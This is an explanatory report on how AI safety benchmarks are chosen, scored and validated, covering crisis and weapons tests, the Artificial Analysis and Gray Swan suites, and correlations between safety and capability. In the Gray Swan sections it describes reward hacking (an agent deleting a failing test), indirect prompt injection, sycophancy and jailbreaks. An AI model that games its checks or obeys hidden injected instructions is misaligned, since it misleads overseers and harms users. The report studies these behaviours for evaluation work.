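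Anthropic's guidance recommends breaking a complicated construct into separate pass-or-fail questions. In this case, a tester might ask whether the model recognised the danger, withheld details of methods, directed the person to human help, and stayed engaged. With a single mark out of ten, a warm tone could make up for a dangerous detail. The guidance also recommends that clinicians help decide borderline cases. If another model does the grading, testers should compare its marks with the clinicians' and report how often they agree. A model should not grade itself or a closely related model, because the grader may overlook the same problems as the model being tested.

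As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single messages. These samples are small for measuring a rare and serious failure. If a model has no failures in 100 randomly chosen conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent (the 95 per cent upper confidence bound). With no failures in 1,000, it could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

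A large general benchmark may contain even fewer relevant cases. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, and identified 332 about mental health. Only 4.5 per cent of those, or about 15, concerned a suicidal crisis. A model could fail all of them with hardly any effect on its overall score. The paper recommends reporting results separately for each clinical area. That would help, but 15 conversations would still be too few to conclude much about how a model handles suicidal crises.

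Even when clinicians rate a large set of conversations, they can only give an informed opinion on whether each reply would be useful. They don't see whether the person then called anyone for help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut the responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent. This large improvement in the replies doesn't establish an equal reduction in injuries or deaths, because some people would have come to no harm after a poor reply and others may come to harm after a good one.

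Relying on simulated users is another weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that they are imperfect and asks researchers to state how they might differ from real people and to check them against real usage where possible. A simulated user who always answers the model's questions can't show what happens when somebody closes the app. The conversations may also miss changes that happen over weeks, such as a user gradually losing touch with friends. Slang and crisis services vary between countries, so a reply that an American clinician rates highly may give a Kenyan user a crisis line number that doesn't work. In the sixth step, the tester should record these limits beside the score, because whoever decides on the release may never read the conversations.

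### A shorter chain for weapons misuse

For weapons misuse, the harm is mass injury or death, and the route to it includes knowledge, planning and practical work. A question-based test covers only part of the knowledge needed. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. The second task is easier, so a high score on a multiple-choice test may show only that a model can pick the right answer from a list. Batalis also points out that a model's ability to find errors that testers have added to published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. That person may have followed a correct protocol and not know what went wrong.

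To examine planning, testers can ask people to write a plan with the model's help. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of one such exercise from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2. Of 16 participants in a task about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier model. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Reporting only the time saved or only the low feasibility scores would be misleading.

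The exercise still ends with a written document, so to learn about practical work, researchers have to watch people at a laboratory bench, as they did in one trial with biology novices. A record for the question test should therefore say that a high score does not establish ability in either planning or practical work.

Anthropic's November definition would exclude the question test, just as the narrowest definition of a safety measurement excluded the virology exam. A developer still needs the result if lack of knowledge is a real obstacle for an attacker, even if the developer classifies it as something else.

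### How well existing measures connect to harm

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani and colleagues tried to reconstruct these connections for measures that other researchers had published. They searched two computing databases for peer-reviewed papers from January 2017 to August 2023, then added works cited in those papers or recommended by experts. They kept papers that proposed a way to measure whether an AI system follows one of eleven ethical principles, and found 791 measures in 257 papers.

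The record for each measure lists the part of the system it applies to, the attribute, any stated criterion, the hazard and the harm. Demographic parity, for instance, compares how often a system gives people from different groups a favourable decision. The attribute is the distribution of decisions, the hazard is an unequal distribution, and the harm may be that people are wrongly denied loans.

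Fairness accounts for 46 per cent of the measures, and fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together make up about 90 per cent. Dignity, solidarity and the other five principles account for the rest. About 57 per cent of the measures apply to the model and 43 per cent to its output, with some counted under both. Only 25 per cent apply to the interaction between the user and the output. Few measures cover a whole system, and most of those concern energy use or emissions.

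Rismani and colleagues found no measures for violence that technology makes easier, or for political and cultural damage to society. None of the papers discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring, though some harms build up slowly. Only 27 per cent of the measures came with an explicit criterion. Without one, a tester can take a measurement but doesn't know which results are safe.

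Most importantly, they found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of one component through to a harm that users experienced. One of the measures, the HONEST score, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. The score is evidence of a hazard, but it doesn't measure how often people read such sentences or how reading them affects people.

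The review's literature search ended before most of the tests in today's safety suites existed, and the review covers ethics measures rather than tests for weapons knowledge or sabotage. The researchers also relied partly on their own judgement to link measures to hazards and harms. Two of them independently coded the first 100 measures and agreed on an approach, then the lead author coded most of the rest. Other researchers might well classify the harms differently, which would change some of the percentages, but a different classification seems unlikely to supply the missing evidence that a measurement predicts harm.

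### What each chain assumes

A chain from a harm to a measurement can look complete and still be wrong. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers who rely on evaluations should publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts. They focus mainly on arguments that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. Anyone who makes such an argument assumes that the evaluators have considered all the relevant threats, that their test tasks are valid proxies, and that they have drawn out the model's full ability.

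A low score on a proxy is reassuring only if any model that could do the dangerous task would also do well on the proxy. Plenty of people who would fail the written part of a driving test can drive, so failing it doesn't show that someone couldn't steal a car. Similarly, a model that does badly on virology questions might still help an attacker in some other way. The suicide example relies on a different assumption, that replies clinicians rate highly make harm less likely. This is plausible, but more ratings of the same kind can't confirm it.

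A model's score can depend heavily on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber evaluation in which UK AISI raised the limit on the text a model could process and generate from 10 million to 100 million tokens, or fragments of text. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI says testers should describe such a result as a lower bound. Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but lowered this to about 6 hours after excluding runs in which the model exploited shortcuts in the tests.

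For the crisis test, good elicitation means recreating the conditions in which a model is likely to fail in ordinary use. In its guidance, Anthropic warns against testing through an API, the interface that programmers use, if the claim is about a consumer chatbot. The consumer product may add instructions and filters that change the replies. OpenAI says its playbook does not settle how outside testers should evaluate propensities, so there is less agreed practice to follow for propensities than for capabilities.

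Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify all three assumptions when the danger is misuse by people, provided they understand the possible routes to harm as well as the attackers do. They doubt that anyone can currently do so for a model acting on its own, because it might find a route that no human had noticed. They propose that regulators halt development when the justification is inadequate. Making developers state their assumptions is useful even without that penalty. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a separate claim in its argument about misalignment, so critics can at least dispute that claim directly.

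A sceptic could say that this method only formalises developers' existing fears. Developers who worry about bioweapons will draw a chain for bioweapons, and their suite will then appear to confirm that bioweapons are what matters. This objection has some support, since Rismani and colleagues found that researchers had produced hundreds of measures for fairness and very few for dignity.

Writing the chain down still helps, because other people can then correct it. A crisis counsellor who reads the route above may notice that it leaves out people who are worried about a friend. Hazard analysis can also uncover failures that nobody anticipated. For example, a team might not think of a chatbot that gives a helpline number and then changes the subject until they ask what happens if each action stops too soon.

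Even so, analysts can ask such questions only about the actions and people they have included. If nobody has thought of a user who asks for a story about his own death, the procedure may never lead to a test for that case. A developer can therefore use a chain from harm to measurement to argue that a measurement is relevant to a particular harm, but needs other evidence to claim that its test suite covers the harms that matter.

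## How published safety suites chose their contents

No safety suite can cover every harm, so its makers need a rule for choosing what to include. Two public comparisons of AI models' safety appeared on 1 December 2026 with quite different contents. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, covers harms that nearly everyone condemns. The Frontier Hazard Tracker from Gray Swan, a firm that attacks models to find their weaknesses, has 17 benchmarks on a wider and more disputed range of behaviour, such as whether AI agents cheat at their work.

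### Harms that nearly everyone condemns

Artificial Analysis limited its index to harms that have no legitimate use and that its industry partners considered most worrying. This lets it avoid settling moral disputes. For example, few people would object to a tester marking refusal as the right answer to a question about how to make nerve gas.

The index combines five tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and the company's own AA-Safety-Adversarial. FORTRESS-AA appears to be a version of a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *Fortress* describes more than 1,000 prompts that experts wrote to get past models' safeguards. The prompts cover weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial offences. The experts worked from US and international law, so anyone who uses the test also adopts a legal standard for what counts as harmful.

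Scale AI pairs each dangerous prompt with a harmless one. It ranks models by how readily they give harmful answers and shows a score in brackets for needless refusals. Artificial Analysis combines both measures into a weighted mean in which refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones, because the harms are so serious.

The weights in a combined score can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests and answers 80 per cent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 92 per cent and answers 96 per cent. With equal weights, B scores 94 and A scores 89. If refusals get three quarters of the weight, A scores 93.5 and B scores 93. A children's homework site and a hospital's toxicology department would need different weights, so a buyer should look at the two rates separately.

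The categories come from NVIDIA and Microsoft's taxonomy of risks for businesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). The taxonomy has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) counts 30 narrower risk types within them. The index so far covers offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It has no tests yet for data protection, human-AI interaction or bias.

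Artificial Analysis says it left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It lists deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as topics for future coverage. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because of sycophancy.

Ease of testing seems to have shaped the list too, although the company doesn't give it as a reason. It also marks non-consensual sexual imagery, model theft and malicious tool calls (an agent using its software tools to do damage) as future scope. Few people defend any of these, so near-universal condemnation doesn't explain their omission. They are, however, harder to test by sending a model a written request and checking whether it refuses.

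People can also agree that a harm is terrible and still disagree about the right reply. The index includes self-harm, but a flat refusal can fail a person in crisis. A buyer choosing a model for a companionship app could use the index to see how the model handles dangerous requests, but not whether it flatters lonely users into staying online.

Privacy is one of the gaps. Spivack and Rosenberger point out in *What Gets Measured Gets Governed* that researchers have built tests of particular privacy risks, such as ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and AgentDAM, but that the industry has not agreed on a standard. Part of the difficulty is context, in the sense Artificial Analysis uses the word. A tester can't mark a disclosure without knowing its purpose, because an agent may need to read a customer's address to send a parcel but should not pass it to an advertiser. Spivack and Rosenberger add that privacy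 laws and norms differ between countries, and that scores may miss systemic harms such as surveillance altogether.

### Who helped to choose

The partners that Artificial Analysis names in connection with the taxonomy include model developers such as NVIDIA, Microsoft, AI21, Inflection, NAVER, Nous Research, Prime Intellect and Reflection, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

A company that helps pick the categories could steer them away from its own weaknesses, or it could innocently pick the problems its customers ask about. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA's safety framework emphasises risks in particular domains and doesn't focus solely on catastrophic ones. The taxonomy has a similar slant, as none of its five areas is devoted to a model escaping human control. That risk matters less to a firm buying a customer-service chatbot than to a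 government.

How the tests are run matters as much as which categories they cover. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, and runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without a separate safety classifier. It aims to reproduce what a motivated attacker would find. The choice is sound for that purpose because anyone who has the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, as Help Net Security explains.

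A bank that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters can use the index to see how the bare model behaves and decide how much protection to add. But the index doesn't show whether the bank's finished product will be safer or less safe than a closed model accessed through its developer's service. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter argues for testing bare models because a company hosting an open model itself wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default.

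### Gray Swan's wider list

Gray Swan (2026) says that its tracker measures how people could misuse AI, how well safeguards prevent harm and how agents behave while carrying out tasks. The Artificial Analysis index has no counterpart to the third category. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the work. For example, a coding agent told to make a failing test pass might delete the test. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

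Another benchmark covers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. The user in these attacks has asked for nothing harmful, so counting refusals would miss the failure. The tracker also includes tests for sycophancy and dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scores 17.0 per cent on sycophancy and 30.7 per cent on dark patterns.

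Some of the behaviour that Artificial Analysis postponed measuring can be scored if someone decides what counts as flattery. The score depends on that decision, so a reader who disagrees with it has reason to discount the score. For a maker of consumer chatbots, a disputable score with a published definition still seems more useful than no score.

The two suites are less independent than they look. Gray Swan developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, and Artificial Analysis lists Gray Swan as a partner. The tracker's five "general" risk areas (security, data protection, harmful content, human-AI interaction and bias) match the five in the NVIDIA and Microsoft taxonomy. Because much of the list has the same origin, the fact that both companies test for a risk is weak evidence that it matters.

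Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last on prompt injection, but that benchmark isn't one of the 12, so the result shows little about how the partnership with NVIDIA affected the new tests.

Gray Swan sells attack testing and protection for AI systems, so it benefits commercially from alarming scores. Its changelog for 2 December lists prompt-injection results for a Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company appears to be evaluating its own work with its own test. An outside laboratory could usefully repeat that evaluation.

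### Why rankings differ

The rankings from Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan are hard to compare directly because Artificial Analysis gives each model an overall score, while Gray Swan ranks models separately on each benchmark. Gray Swan's rankings include from 20 models on reward hacking to 54 on chemical misuse. Some models also have many more results than others. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 and Gemini 4 Neon has 8, so averaging each model's available results would compare the two on different sets of tests.

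Even within the tracker, which developer's models rank as safest depends on the benchmark. iAfrica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places on reward hacking, with GPT-6.2 Astra cheating least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent. On prompt injection, however, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon came first.

Models sometimes rank in the same order on different measurements. Of three models released in November, GPT-6.2 Astra did best, GPT-6.2 Sol came second and Gemini 4 Neon third on chemical misuse, biological misuse and reward hacking.

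In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues applied a statistical method from educational testing, which infers hidden traits from patterns of answers, to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They found three factors, including refusal strictness and truthfulness. If safety has several dimensions that vary somewhat independently, an index made mostly of refusal tests will favour strict models, while a test of cheating may favour others, and both rankings could be correct.

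A check for real disagreement between the two companies would start with their most similar tests. Gray Swan's chemical and biological benchmarks and the Artificial Analysis index all measure whether a model helps someone who intends harm. If the same version of a model did well on one and badly on the other, the likely causes would be differences in attacks, filters or grading. Different results on the index and the reward-hacking benchmark would not be surprising, because those tests are less alike.

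The unit of measurement can also mislead. Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7 per cent on chemical misuse is the chance that its safeguards break within one attempt. Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3 per cent on prompt injection, as iAfrica reports it, is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. If each attempt on Neon had an independent 5.7 per cent chance, an attacker who made 15 would get through about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn and some targets are harder, so the 59 per cent only illustrates how much the unit matters. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the prompt-injection figures as attack success rates without mentioning the 15 attacks, so its readers can't tell whether the figures cover one attempt or several.

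### Lists set by committee and by law

MLCommons, a consortium of industry and academic researchers that has made performance benchmarks since 2018, uses a working group to choose the hazard categories for its safety benchmark. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) presented an early version. Version 1.0, released in December 2024 and called AILuminate, had 12 categories. Some are harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons. Others, including defamation, privacy and specialised advice on subjects such as medicine and law, depend far more on context.

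A committee can include such categories because its members can agree on a definition and apply it. They may decide, for example, that medical advice without a warning to see a professional is a violation. Two testers can then mark the same reply the same way. The definition may still do a poor job of separating safe advice from unsafe advice, since a model can add the warning to dangerous advice and omit it from sound advice.

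Legislators and regulators can oblige developers to examine risks that neither customers nor partners have asked about. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign this part of the code must also identify other systemic risks their model could pose, for instance to public health or fundamental rights.

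A developer cannot meet that last duty with a fixed suite, because a benchmark's makers choose its contents before the next model exists, and the developer has to ask what is new about that model. Even if the model scored perfectly on tests of all four named risks, the developer would still have to answer that question.

Several suites that are not legal instruments focus on much the same risks. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes how Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, tracks models from 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Gray Swan lists chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control as its catastrophic risks. Both lists start from severe harm, so they cover little of the harm that is small, common and slow. Concordia's four domains also leave out manipulation.

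EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* presents an index whose dimensions derive partly from requirements in the AI Act. A law can specify what evaluators should include, but usually not how to combine the scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 70 overall, which the index grades as "Good", but its component scores are 49, 93 and 68, and the index would grade a 49 as "Poor". The overall grade would mislead a regulator who cared about that one dimension.

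### What benchmark developers say about their own work

Few people have asked the makers of safety benchmarks what they think the results are for. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five of them for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry and one in a university, and the topics they worked on included mental health, bias, toxicity and human well-being. The researchers asked open questions about how the participants built, used and updated benchmarks, then coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

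The participants said benchmarks should help developers improve their models, track progress and compare companies. One thought benchmarks could be used to hold developers to account by a standard the developers had not set themselves. But the participants often didn't know whether anybody used their benchmarks. One had put his on a public website and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether any company had adopted it.

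The industry participants didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions either. They relied on internal tests, attacks by red teams (people who try to make a system fail), user logs and user feedback. One participant suspected that companies often publish safety benchmarks as public relations, and complained that nothing in particular follows from a good or a bad score.

These remarks support the advice to start from a decision, which internal testers can do more easily than the makers of public benchmarks. But relying on internal tests hurts outsiders such as buyers, who can't check the evidence because companies rarely share the tests.

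The five interviews offer some evidence of how a benchmark can stop meeting its users' needs, but they can't show how common this is. Li and colleagues recruited largely through their own contacts and social media, and participants may have wanted to appear competent. None of the five listed weapons or hacking as a focus, and practice may well differ in those areas.

It also shows how ease of scoring affects a suite's contents without being noticed. Developers ask several people to label each reply to a test item as harmful or harmless, and want them to agree. The participant who worked on mental health held training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling, because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. Developers can also raise agreement by dropping the disputed items. The review by Yu and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, found that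 94 per cent of safety benchmarks disclosed some uncertainty about their labels, and that developers often excluded borderline cases by setting a minimum level of agreement.

Discarding replies on which clinicians disagree makes the score more precise but the test less like real life. Suppose clinicians agree on 700 of 1,000 replies and the developer discards the other 300. A model could get all 700 right and still handle the difficult conversations badly, and those may be where it most needs testing.

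One participant said that people in different parts of the world consider different stereotypes offensive, and she wanted benchmarks to cover that range of views instead of requiring a single answer. For a model sold in many countries, her approach would show whose standards the model meets. It would not set a passing score, so someone would still have to decide which disagreements should stop a release.

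### Upkeep and retirement

A suite can also become outdated after publication. Only one of the five participants regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and did not plan to, because they lacked time, money or new data, or saw no sign that anyone was using the test.

The participant who did update his benchmark gives each dataset an expected expiry date, because he assumes developers will soon have any public prompt in their training data. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, and Scale AI publishes 500 of its prompts and keeps a private set. But readers can't judge the quality of questions they can't see, so a partly public set is a reasonable compromise.

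The harms also change. Li and colleagues report a participant's example of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which had recently become common online. A health benchmark written before then would contain little that tests for it. Another participant described trying to keep up with online communities that invent new ways around safeguards.

Staleness of this kind is harder to notice than saturation because the scores may not show it. A test of harmful slang can keep producing a wide spread of scores for years after teenagers stop using it. To detect this, the test's owner has to compare its items with recent conversations, which academic developers often can't obtain.

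Li and colleagues found no convention for numbering versions of safety benchmarks or announcing when support for them will end, as software developers do for their work. They propose that companies and academics agree on conditions for revising or retiring a test, such as saturation, a change in what people mean by the harm, or a growing gap between the test items and real use. They also suggest that a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect feedback from users and pass it on.

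Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis already do some of this. Gray Swan has a changelog, and its prompt-injection benchmark is at version 2.0. Artificial Analysis keeps its launch results separate from a live leaderboard. But frequent changes make trends harder to follow, since a higher score may reflect an easier test. If an evaluator runs the old and new versions once on the same models and publishes both results, readers can tell a change in the test from a change in the models.

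A suite's published rule is often only one of the rules that determined its contents. The contents of the Artificial Analysis index, for example, reflect consensus, ease of testing and, through FORTRESS, law. The table treats the four main rules separately.

| Rule for choosing | What it favours | What it tends to omit |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Harms with an undisputed right answer, such as help with weapons | Sycophancy, bias and manipulation, and anything the people consulted don't worry about |
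| Law | Harms that legislators or regulators have named, whether or not customers care about them | Harmful behaviour that is legal, or newer than the law |
| Threat model | Severe harms with a route that somebody has described | Small, common or slow harms, and routes that nobody has thought of |
| Ease of scoring | Single written requests, and replies that raters label alike | Long conversations, agents' actions and borderline cases |

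## Checking that a score measures safety and not general capability

A test can qualify for a suite under any of these four rules and still measure little more than a model's general capability. Before relying on a test, a team can check whether its score adds information beyond a general capability score, and whether it ranks models in much the same order as other tests of the same construct.

A useless test can pass either check alone. If each model's safety score were a random number, the score would pass the first check because it is unrelated to capability, but it would also be unrelated to every other safety test. A general-knowledge quiz relabelled as an honesty test would pass the second check because it ranks models the same way as other relabelled quizzes, but it would add no information beyond a capability score.

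Social scientists call the ideas behind these checks convergent validity (tests meant to measure the same thing correlate) and discriminant validity (tests meant to measure different things correlate less). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge to some degree.

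### Comparing safety scores with capability

Ren and colleagues ran the first check on a wide range of safety benchmarks in 2024, to see which ones lent themselves to safetywashing (passing off a more capable model as a safer one). The models they tested, such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, are long out of date, so their figures are now history, but anyone can repeat the method on newer models:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Rescale each benchmark to the same average and spread.
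2. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that spreads the models out most. Each model's value on this sum is its capability score. This one number captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the scores.
3. Reverse any safety score for which a high number is bad, so that higher always means safer.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety score.

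A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test, the ranks of the last two models differ by one place each. The squared differences add up to 2, and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the safety ranks are instead 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, the squared differences are 9, 1, 4, 4 and 4, which add up to 22, and the correlation is 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. The first safety test orders the models almost exactly as a capability test would, while the order from the second has little relation to capability.

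Five models are too few for a firm conclusion. Five of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so an unrelated test would reach that level by chance about once in 24 times.

Ren and colleagues judged their results against two reference points. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 0.4 as low.

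| What the test is about | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Text items written to fool older models | ANLI | 0.82 |
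| Social bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three attack methods on HarmBench | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Power-seeking and harm in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.46 to −0.53 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons and hacking | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. A developer could probably raise its score on any of the first seven tests in the table by training a bigger model, with no safety work. TruthfulQA scores also had a 0.83 correlation with the amount of computation used in training.

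These results are hard to guess in advance. A clever model might see through crude tricks, which would make resistance to attack a form of capability. But resistance to attack might also be unrelated to capability, just as a person's resistance to poison is unrelated to intelligence. The data support the first argument for tests that alter or craft ordinary text items, and the second for jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

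Sometimes a score correlates with general capability because of its formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 per cent. Many researchers measure calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right a proportion p of the time, the Brier score is (p − c)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term measures calibration. The second term shrinks as accuracy approaches 100 per cent, so a more accurate model can get a better score without being better calibrated.

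The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and lower scores are better. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and gives each answer 60 per cent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. Another model is right 95 per cent of the time but gives each answer 80 per cent confidence. It is less well calibrated, but its Brier score is only 0.07, of which 0.0225 comes from miscalibration. In the 2024 data from Ren and colleagues, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across chat models. The correlation fell to 0.20 when they used only the calibration part. The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare two calibration methods on one model.

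### How the choice of models changes the result

Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Most results were similar, but some differed greatly. For plain HarmBench requests, the correlation was −0.66 among base models and −0.18 among chat models. For the ambiguous BBQ questions, it was 0.31 among base models and −0.37 among chat models. The HarmBench difference may arise because base models have little training in refusal, so more capable ones give more usable answers to harmful requests.

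The correlation also depends on the range of capability in the sample. The 26 chat models ran from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 180 billion, but a buyer usually chooses among a few strong models. Suppose ten models have capability ranks 1 to 10, with 1 the best, and their safety ranks are 3, 4, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10. The correlation is 0.90, so the safety test looks redundant. Among the four most capable models, however, it is −0.6. A buyer who chose from those four by capability could end up with one of the two less safe models, and the safety test results would have shown this.

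A team should calculate the correlation between the safety score and general capability on models similar to those it is choosing between. There will be few such models, so the correlation will be imprecise, and it helps to look at each model's scores as well.

### Whether tests with the same label agree

Tests with the same name can also measure different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (September 2026) ran the second check on a large scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the aims their makers described, under labels such as "reasoning", "refusal" and "bias".

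They then left out eight benchmarks whose rankings they didn't trust. On four, the best model barely outscored the middle one. On the other four, scores seemed to depend on whether models answered in the expected format. One of these, bAbI, has questions about how to get from one place to another. The instructions called for one-word answers, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as "west north", and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

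Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models in similar orders, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. For pairs that shared the label refusal, safety detection (recognising unsafe text) or bias, the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative, so a model could do well on one refusal test and badly on another.

Desai and colleagues also looked at answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they used two methods to predict whether a model would pass a question. One assumed that a single hidden trait governs a model's answers on both benchmarks, and the other assumed a separate trait for each benchmark. If separate traits predict much better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen pass as more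 likely to be a pass than a randomly chosen fail. Separate traits raised AUC by an average of 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label and 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label.

The largest gain, 0.062, was between tests of refusal and tests of over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, as one would expect if some models are stricter than others. Strictness might be one trait that helps on refusal tests and hurts on over-refusal tests, but the single-trait method can't represent scores that move in opposite directions, so the size of this gain should be interpreted with care.

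### Agreement that comes from the format

The format of a test had a surprisingly large effect on how it ranked models. SGBench's multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free-text replies. In a regression across pairs of benchmarks, sharing a format had about twice the weight of sharing a label (0.28 against 0.14). When Desai and colleagues classified format only by whether a language model marked the test, format had a weight of 0.53 and the label did not help to predict similarity. Bias tests had the same problem, with one benchmark's scores for gender bias and racial bias resembling each other more than two benchmarks' scores for gender bias did.

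If two tests of a construct agree, a team should check whether they share a format. Agreement between a multiple-choice test and a set of free-text conversations on how models rank is better evidence that both measure the construct than agreement between two multiple-choice tests.

General capability can also make two tests agree. Suppose two honesty tests correlate with each other at 0.6, and each correlates with capability at 0.8. A partial correlation estimates how closely the tests would agree among equally capable models. Here it is (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²), or about −0.11, so capability accounts for all of the agreement. Desai and colleagues did not make this adjustment but suggest it for future work. It could change their findings about the safety tests, since those labelled ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability tests than with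 one another.

Individual benchmarks can also be mislabelled. In BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, a model may be told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests. The average difference in correlation was 0.15 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

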